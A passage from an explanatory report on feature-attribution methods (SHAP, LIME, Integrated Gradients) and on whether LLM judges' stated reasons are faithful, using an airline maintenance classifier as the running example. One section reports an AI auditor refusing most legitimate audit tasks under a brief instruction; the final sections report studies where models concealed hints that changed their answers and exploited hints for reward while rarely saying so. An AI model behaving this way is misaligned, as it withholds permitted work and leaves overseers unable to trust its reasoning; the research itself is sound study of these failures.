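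Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. The full report and the empty one get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match both scores exactly. On the four scores above, Kernel SHAP again gives +0.385 and −0.335.

LIME's best-known demonstration shows how an explanation can help an auditor find a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% right on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME gave high attributions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

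### Integrated Gradients

LIME and sampled Shapley values need only the model's inputs and outputs. Integrated Gradients also needs the network's gradients, so only someone who has the weights can use it. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly, and it is the closest thing a neural network has to a linear model's weight for that input.

A gradient taken at the input itself can miss the point, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy is to start from a baseline input x′, move in a straight line to the real input x, and add up the gradients along the way:

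IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, and using more points if they don't.

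For text, the path runs through the numbers in the word vectors, and the software adds up the attributions of all the numbers that belong to one word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every vector is zero. No real sentence matches this baseline or the points halfway along the path, where the vector for "injury" has half its original length and stands for no word. The researchers argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit for a word that doesn't matter.

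### What the axioms guarantee

Each of these methods could be one arbitrary recipe among many. The argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms. Lundberg and Lee use three:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions sum exactly to the model's score for this input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. (In the linear example, a word the report lacks still counts as a feature with the value 0, which is why it could receive −0.31.)
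- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its attribution does not fall.

Only one set of attributions of the summed form meets all three properties. LIME with its usual weights breaks local accuracy, as the prediction of 0.22 showed, and can break consistency.

The attributions from Integrated Gradients also sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Two networks that give the same output for every input always get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. A theorem shows that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

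Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are each the only method that satisfies their own set of axioms, yet they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in score, which is 1, to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute one half to each number. The researchers concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

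The guarantees ensure that the attributions in an explanation add up to a certain difference, but not that this was the right difference to explain. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which analysts should report.

### What the analyst still has to choose

The attributions depend on the baseline, even when the report and the encoder stay the same. Suppose the analyst replaces the two words with a neutral filler instead of deleting them, and the encoder scores the version with neither word at 0.30. Assume for simplicity that the other three scores do not change. The attributions become +0.285 for "injury" and −0.435 for "no", which sum to −0.15. Together, the two words now lower the score by three times the small amount by which they raised it under the deletion baseline.

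Attributions also depend on the unit of text. If the analyst treats "no injury" as a single phrase, it gets one attribution of +0.05, which hides the opposing contributions of "no" and "injury". The phrase may well be the more natural unit for a reviewer who wants to know whether "no injury" counted as an injury, but an auditor studying negation needs a separate value for each word. Captum, a library of attribution methods, lets the analyst choose the unit by supplying a mask that groups inputs. It then adds each group back as a block and gives every member the same value.

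The analyst must also decide what fills the gap when a word is missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common answers, which in the maintenance case would look like this:

| Rule | What replaces "injury" after "no" |
|---|---|
| Single reference | The same thing every time, such as a blank or mask token |
| Marginal | Words from other reports, regardless of context ("no Tuesday") |
| Conditional | Words likely to follow in this report ("no damage", "no leak", often "no injury" itself) |

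The marginal and conditional rules give the same attributions only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. The marginal rule makes the encoder score text unlike anything a technician would write. The conditional rule avoids that, but it needs a second model to predict the missing words, and it spreads credit among words that predict each other. If "injury" nearly always follows "no" in these reports, then "no" already implies "injury" and receives some of its credit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule, then suggest assuming independence to simplify the computation, which turns the rule into the marginal one.

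In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain a text encoder that judges whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. Their SHAP variant hid tokens in groups to save time, and it explained log-odds. Their Integrated Gradients started from an input made entirely of padding tokens, which the encoder scored at 11.7% for rigor, and used 30 points. To compare the methods, they masked tokens in order of attribution and measured how far the score moved on average. The two did about equally well, at 0.222 and 0.225. But their attributions had a correlation of 0.367 across 80,901 tokens, so the two methods would often have highlighted different words for a reader.

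The same study tested whether a language model could produce the attributions. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose which tokens to mask and received the encoder's scores, then wrote an attribution for each token. Its explanations scored below 0.03 on the masking test. Newer models may do better, but asking a language model to imitate the attribution procedure is a poor substitute for running it.

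### Explaining an LLM judge

An LLM judge produces text, so the analyst first has to pick a number to explain. For a verdict, that number can be the probability of the token that names the label. For a longer reply, Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes explaining each output token in turn, with the earlier ones held fixed. Eight input tokens and six output tokens give a table of 48 attributions, which is more than most reviewers want. The analyst can instead compare whole replies and explain how similar the reply to a changed input is to the original.

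The judge's input also includes the rubric. An auditor can vary the words of the report or remove the rubric's clauses one at a time, keeping the other text fixed. Removing clauses shows which rule the verdict depended on. This test can't be run on a small classifier, which takes no rubric as input.

Every altered version costs at least one call to the model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, give a worked count for permutation SHAP, the variant that samples orders. They asked three small open models for the probability that a borrower would repay, based on 21 facts about the loan. A single order starts with all 21 facts hidden and reveals them one by one, which makes 22 versions. Each version needs something in the hidden places, so the software tries five typical loan records and averages the results. With four random orders, the count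 is

4 orders × (21 + 1) versions × 5 background records = 440 calls

for one loan. Kernel SHAP would have needed about 2,205 by their estimate. They explained 250 loans, which comes to 110,000 calls per model.

The true figure is probably higher. According to the documentation of SHAP, the software library they used, the program goes through each order forwards and then in reverse. ModelOriented, which publishes a similar tool for the R programming language, counts each pair of passes as one more than twice the number of features in evaluations. That makes 4 × 43 × 5 = 860 calls per loan, so Kernel SHAP needs about two and a half times as many calls, rather than five times as many. The reverse pass is still useful, because a single pair of passes gives exact Shapley values for any model in which features interact only in pairs.

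Text requires more model calls than loan records because it has more features. The medical texts averaged about 400 tokens, and the formula gives 4 × 401 × 5 = 8,020 calls at that length. Treating 20 sentences as the units and deleting the missing ones would reduce this to 4 × 21 = 84 calls, but it would not show which words in a sentence mattered. Four orders is a small sample, so the attributions will vary somewhat from run to run.

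### When the model returns no probabilities

The provider of a hosted LLM judge decides what information is returned with each reply. Mindful Modeler notes that some hosted models return no token probabilities and others return only those of the few most likely tokens. Integrated Gradients cannot be used in either case.

AlMarri and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write its probability in the reply. This works with any provider, but it explains the written probability, which may differ from the one behind the model's verdict.

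Another option is to use only the verdict, scored 1 if the judge applies the label and 0 if it doesn't. LIME explicitly allows this. With a cut-off of 0.5, the four scores in the two-word example become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the Shapley values are +0.5 for "injury" and −0.5 for "no", so the words still have opposite effects. But if a word raises the judge's score from 10% to 45% and no version of the report crosses the cut-off, every attribution is zero. Asking for each verdict ten times and using the share of positive answers would recover some of this detail if the judge's replies vary, but it would increase the number of calls from 440 to 4,400.

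### Cheaper models as stand-ins

The expense has kept these methods out of routine use with large models. According to *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026), a LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 GPT-4o decisions takes about 50,000 queries and costs more than $100, or about $2 per decision. The paper proposes running the queries on a small, cheap model and using its attributions to explain the large one.

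Using a proxy to explain a large model makes sense only if the two models respond alike, so Liu and colleagues check this in two stages. Before using a proxy on a task, they compute explanations from both models on up to 50 cases and run a statistical test of whether the proxy's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the large model's own. Fidelity is how often the simple model behind an explanation correctly predicts the large model's answers to altered inputs. Then, for each new case, they use the proxy only if it gives the same answer as the large model. Otherwise, they compute the explanation from the large model itself.

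They report that proxies kept over 90% of the fidelity at 9.5% of the cost for GPT-4o. With the best proxy available through a paid service, the saving was about 90% for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and 79% for multiple-choice exam questions, where the models disagreed more often. The saving was usually smaller for cheaper target models. The test's approvals of proxies were correct in about 99% of cases.

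Explanations of GPT-4o's exam answers computed with a seven-billion-parameter proxy predicted 80.8% of its responses to altered questions, while explanations computed from GPT-4o itself predicted 88.0%. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, a simple model that always predicted the original answer would also do fairly well, so the seven-point gap in fidelity may matter more than it seems to. Liu and colleagues expect the match between the proxy and GPT-4o to weaken on problems that require difficult reasoning.

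A proxy that has passed the test seems reasonable for an auditor surveying thousands of decisions, because the auditor works with averages, which are what the test checks. It is much less suitable for explaining a single disputed decision. The check on individual cases compares only the two models' answers, so a proxy that gave the same answer for a different reason would pass. When a mechanic appeals, the airline should compute the explanation from the model that made the decision, which it can afford at a few dollars a case.

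## When do feature attributions mislead?

Even exact Shapley values, computed from the model that made the decision, can mislead a reviewer. The easiest mistake is to treat a word's attribution as a forecast of how the score would change if the word were deleted. Deleting "injury" may not lower the score, even if the word has an attribution of +0.385.

### One explanation, two opposite models

Encoder A in this table is the invented text encoder of the previous section. Encoder B is another that the airline might have trained.

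| Words kept | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "injury" only | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| "no" only | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In encoder B, adding "injury" first raises the score by 0.82, and adding it second lowers the score by 0.05. Its Shapley value is therefore +0.385 and that of "no" is −0.335, so encoders A and B have identical explanations for this report. Yet deleting "injury" from the full report lowers A's score from 0.15 to 0.08 and raises B's from 0.15 to 0.20.

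Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that this problem is general for numeric features. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the summing property of the previous section, with the model's average score on the baseline as the starting value. Linearity concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each feature: there, each feature must get the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs three conditions:

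- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the case at hand.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and differently outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any model behavior near the case. Suppose an auditor uses a rule to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with the feature. The rule's worst-case accuracy on models where the score rises and its worst-case accuracy on models where it falls add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

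Two models with a single feature, the hours a mechanic had worked, show how an attribution can mislead. The baseline consists of two typical reports, at 2 and 10 hours, and the current report is at 6. The first model scores 0.20 at 2 hours, 0.50 at 6, 0.60 at 7 and 0.40 at 10. The second is its mirror image around 6 hours, scoring 0.40 at 2, 0.50 at 6, 0.40 at 7 and 0.20 at 10. Both average 0.30 on the baseline, so a complete method must give the hours +0.20 in both. Yet one more hour raises the first model's score by 0.10 and lowers the second's by 0.10. Because the attribution only compares 6 hours with 2 and 10, an auditor can't use it to predict whether the score would rise or fall at 7.

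The theorem assumes a continuous feature, so it doesn't cover a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. But words can cause the same problem when they interact, as encoders A and B show.

The theorem covers a worst case, and training might rarely produce the models that its proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small and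 none of them classified text, but the results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice.

The theorem does not rule out some reliable answers. In a linear model, all the common methods recover the effect of a change exactly, and a plain gradient is reliable in any smooth model if the change is small enough.

Later work has mostly extended the limits. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative only if the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that fit the prediction alone. SHAP meets this standard for shallow decision trees, which people can read without it, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients don't meet it for smooth functions in general, but do when the function changes slowly enough. A developer could therefore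 make an explanation informative by disclosing how simple the model is, or by vouching that the explanation holds for all cases close to the one being explained. Without that, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

Some people use feature attributions to learn what to change to get a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that for some models, no attribution method can both always indicate a helpful change and vary smoothly as the input varies.

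### Highlights that survive without the model

Some explanations fail more crudely because they have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that an attribution method rates as important. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so the maps should change.

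Maps from plain gradients changed when researchers randomized the network's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network they randomized. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and the Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

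After several blocks of layers were randomized, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The map's rank correlation with the original dropped to about zero when signs were included. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input's shape remains visible regardless of what the network computes. In text, the same multiplication could give larger attributions to words with long embedding vectors.

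*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomization on images and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test to check a new image classifier.

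The reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation more than it weakens the case for randomization tests. If a highlight on the airline's own reports stays the same after the model's weights are randomized, it is useless to the airline, whatever happens on other data. If the highlight changes, the test shows only that it depends on the weights in some way. The airline can run this test on its own encoder but not on a rented LLM judge, because it can't alter the judge's weights.

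### Which method should a reviewer believe?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had come across explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. The interviewees paid little attention to differences in the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them look at the top k features, and the LIME and Shapley results for the hydraulic report, with k = 2, illustrate them:

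| Measure | What must match | LIME and Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Both methods list the feature | 2 of 2 |
| Sign agreement | Both list it with the same sign | 2 of 2 |
| Rank agreement | Both list it in the same position | 0 of 2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same sign and same position | 0 of 2 |

The other two measures are the rank correlation over a chosen set of features and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

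One study compared six attribution methods on a neural network that sorted news by topic, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on their top 11 words. The methods disagreed less on a reoffending dataset with seven features. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they worked on whole segments of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, working on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Having many small features probably increases disagreement, which is a reason to explain a long report by sentence before explaining it by word.

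The study then showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, about a third appealed to intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but these answers don't suggest an established practice for resolving conflicts.

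Intuition is a particularly poor guide to whether an attribution is faithful to the model. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a text encoder that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The study extracted the passages that drove the predictions, then tested the model on those passages alone and on the text without them. The passages scored well on both tests but differed substantially from legal experts' reasons. A reviewer who judged explanations by whether they made legal sense might well have rejected faithful ones.

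Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace many apparent failures to a choice that the analyst did not state, so that the method measured something other than what the reader assumed. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses two known sources of disagreement, interactions and correlations between features, by dividing the cases into regions where these have as little influence as possible. In encoder A, for instance, "injury" adds 0.70 in reports without "no" and 0.07 in reports with it. Explaining the two groups separately would show this difference, whereas a single average of 0.385 describes neither group.

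*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of their decisions. This would reduce some confusion for reviewers, but two methods can give similar explanations that are both misleading, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients would for the hours worked.

The sizes of feature attributions seem less dependable than their rankings, at least when the representation of a feature changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands. Kernel SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its sampling noise in all six conditions tested. In the most extreme condition, the attribution changed substantially in up to 94% of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking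 more than the age bands did.

### Features that occur together

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of strongly correlated features can simultaneously reflect the model accurately, stay the same after retraining and order every feature. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the rest. The official reason for rejecting an applicant would then depend on the seed.

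The proof is short, and the researchers checked it by machine. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but this figure comes from a preprint by independent researchers, and others have yet to confirm it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines a related case and finds that different kinds of model can have different SHAP attributions even when their predictions match.

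Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This brought reversals below 1%, and interchangeable features come out tied. The average is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the data support. It is less useful to the rejected applicant, because only one of those models made the decision, and that model may actually have relied on income.

Correlation can also hide discrimination. If a lender's model uses both ethnicity and postcode, SHAP divides the attribution between them according to how they are correlated, so ethnicity may appear to have little influence. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns against clearing a model of discrimination on this evidence. Correlated features also lead attribution methods to score impossible inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion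 Detection* (2026) restricts the method to network traffic that could occur, and argues that a feature ranking is credible only if others can inspect the altered inputs and baselines used to produce it.

### Faults that nobody looked for

An auditor who reviews explanations for a sample of cases sees only those cases. Suppose the classifier misses injuries in the night-shift reports from one base, which make up 4% of all reports. A random sample of 50 reports would contain two of them on average, and would have about a one-in-eight chance of containing none. Any that do appear might not look odd, since their attributions would go to ordinary words. If the shift isn't among the features, no attribution can point to it.

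Günther and colleagues also cite work showing that a model's owner can deliberately manipulate many local explanations, so an auditor should not depend on explanations that the owner alone controls.

### Asking the model directly

Auditors make many of these mistakes by inferring an answer they could have got by running the model. To learn whether deleting "injury" lowers the score, the airline can delete the word and rerun the model. One extra query to each encoder is enough to tell A from B.

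Answering a question about the whole system takes more queries than answering one about a single decision, but it can take fewer than a feature attribution. To find out how the classifier treats "no injury", the auditor could score 200 reports that contain the phrase, each with and without it. This takes 400 calls, about a twentieth of the 8,020 that permutation SHAP would need for a single text of 400 tokens.

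Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct queries can succeed where complete and linear attributions fail. They consider a test of whether a feature affects the score at all. The auditor tries n random values of the feature within a range δ and concludes that it matters if any of them moves the score. The test never raises a false alarm. If the feature can move the score by at least ε, the chance of detecting this is

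1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features changing together, the researchers put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for just over 90%, because it grows exponentially with the number of features. The auditor also has to know L, or assume it.

Auditors need fewer queries when they choose them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) audits a language model by estimating one stated quantity, such as the difference in accuracy between two groups, and picks each query to narrow the range of plausible values until the range supports a claim. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the model's owner prepares a pool of test cases that reveal little else about the model, and the auditor chooses among them. This protects trade secrets,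 but the owner could also leave embarrassing cases out of the pool.

Each direct query answers only one question, so someone still has to think to ask about night shifts.

### Can a language model think of the questions?

In November 2026, Liu and Yang gave that job to language models in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small neural networks (105 to 38,401 weights) to predict death within a month. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only above a certain laboratory value, and others contained none. For the audit, they trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This network underestimated the group's log-odds of death by 1.60. A network trained on correct records served as the control.

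The main auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In some runs it had only the weights, printed in the prompt. In others it could write and run calculations, with access to either the weights or only the network's predictions.

With the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and it reported none in the 21 runs on networks without one. Having the weights made no measurable difference. The audit for the biased group went as follows, where overlap is the number of patients in both the true group and the reported one, divided by the number in either:

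| Auditor | Found the group | Best overlap | False alarms on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, with weights | 3 of 3 | 0.99–1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| Astra, predictions only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with weights | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with weights | 1 of 1 | 0.52 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with weights | 0 of 1 | 0.05 | 1 of 1 |
| Script, exhaustive search | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
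| Script, regression tree | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0 of 1 |

The exhaustive script checked combinations of up to three yes-or-no characteristics with an optional age limit, and finished in under a second. Like the two Sol models, it put the age limit at 70, which explains the overlap of about a half. Liu and Yang point out that they designed the script's search knowing what sort of group they had planted, whereas Astra designed its own search.

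Astra did much worse without the calculator. On networks of 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction in only one of three runs. With a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually saying that the question had no unique answer. It stopped refusing when given a longer instruction to choose a defensible reading and continue. Telling it which reference to compare against led to false alarms on the control in every run that answered.

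Astra's repairs also went badly. When asked to raise the biased group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it added 0.8 for every patient in all three runs. This minimized the largest single error but did not change the gap between the groups. When given a tolerance and the calculator, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better in a fifth of a second.

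Even the accurate runs can mislead. On networks with nothing planted, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These were real features of the network, and Astra reported their sizes correctly. But they were small and arose by chance during training, so a reader who ignored the sizes could mistake them for discoveries.

The study did not run SHAP or LIME on the same networks, so it doesn't show that they would have missed the biased group. Its audit prompt also specified the kind of fault to look for, which was groups with distorted risk. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) sets a harder task, with a prompt that does not mention planted flaws and calls for every relationship that medical knowledge would not predict.

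The largest gap is between these networks and a text classifier. The biased network had 11 named inputs, and its fault depended on three of them. A maintenance report has no named inputs, so the airline would first have to label its reports by base, shift, type of job and phrasing. Neither a script nor a language model restricted to those labels could find a fault that depended on something else.

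## Does a language model's stated reason show why it decided?

An LLM judge can explain a verdict by generating a few more tokens, whereas permutation SHAP needs hundreds or thousands of model calls. A stated reason such as "Nobody was hurt" is also easier to read than a column of numbers. Many researchers take such text at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 papers in medical AI and 17 of 27 in work on autonomous systems.

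A language model writes its rationale the same way it writes everything else, one likely token after another, and no step in this process identifies which words of the report raised the probability of the verdict. The judge would probably have written "Nobody was hurt" even if the actual reason it left off the injury label was that the report was short or came from a base where injuries are rare.

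### Reasons before and after the verdict

If a prompt asks the judge for its verdict first and its reason second, the stated reason cannot have influenced the verdict. The judge generates the reason by continuing text that already contains the verdict, and the natural continuation is an argument for that verdict.

A judge model writes its chain of thought before its verdict. That reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model computes the verdict, so it can affect the outcome, but it may not. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting chains short and inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

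*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites two studies from the same year on when a model settles on its answer. Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activations and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep generating reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that text beyond about 70–85% of the chain of thought's length has a diminishing influence on the answer. Some of a chain of thought can therefore be a justification generated after the model has decided, even though it appears before the stated answer.

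Even if a model's chain of thought fully determines its verdict, the chain can omit what led the model to reason that way. For example, a line in the header of a maintenance report might push the model towards a conclusion, and the model might then argue for that conclusion in its chain of thought using only the body of the report. Researchers test for this by adding such a line to the report.

### The hint test

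In the maintenance case, the test would go like this:

1. Run the judge on the hydraulic report and record its verdict, which is no injury label.
2. Add a cue that points to a different verdict, such as "The chief inspector believes this was an injury", and run the judge again.
3. Compare the verdicts. If the second has moved to the label that the cue suggests, count the case as influenced. Otherwise, set it aside.
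4. Read the rationale in each influenced case and check whether it mentions the cue.

The score is the share of influenced cases in which the rationale mentions the cue. Following the inspector might be reasonable and doesn't lower the score. The score falls only when the rationale argues from "pump" and "replaced" without mentioning the inspector.

The test doesn't require understanding how the network works, because the experimenter knows one cause of the verdict, having added it to the prompt. Almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers, so researchers check whether answers move to the suggested option more often than to the other wrong ones. The test can only find influences that someone thought to add.

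Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where they added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the example answers in a pattern. These features changed the models' answers on a set of reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the features. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which is generally sceptical of such findings, explains that the answer could not have depended on the question only through the reasoning text, because roughly the same kind of text accompanied different answers.

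Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, also often leave out what changed their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain isn't evidence of a full account. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more and more for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

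### Twelve open models

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights and 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with one, for a total of 41,832 runs.

All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A third put it in a metadata tag, a fourth described it as what an automated grader expected, and a fifth described it as obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth only moved it to the top of the list, which rarely changed the model's answer, so the main results exclude that hint.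 The other five changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that contained them.

Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then checked whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A straight-line fit on model size, measured by the number of parameters in use, accounted for only 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

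How often models acknowledged a hint depended about as much on the kind of hint as on the model. In their reasoning text, models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of influenced cases and the grader in 77.7%, but the professor in only 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Young suggests this may be because training encourages models to flag ethical violations. The pattern is a problem for auditors because the hints acknowledged least often are the ones an LLM judge is most likely to encounter at work. Maintenance reports, for example, will include a senior colleague's opinion or the verdict from an earlier review more often than a stolen answer key.

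Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tests a judge only with harmful-looking cues could greatly overestimate how reliable its rationales are.

### How the scorer changes the result

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a possibly updated model, and a more lenient definition of acknowledgment. The definition matters a great deal. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three scorers on the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 phrase patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4%. Passing the unmatched cases to a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7% already mentioned.

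| Hint | Phrase patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The phrase patterns detect a mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. For example, a chain of thought might begin "The professor favours B, but let me work it out", go through some chemistry and arrive at B. It mentions the professor, but a reader would conclude that the answer came from the chemistry. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with the professor, the phrase patterns found an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in two cases.

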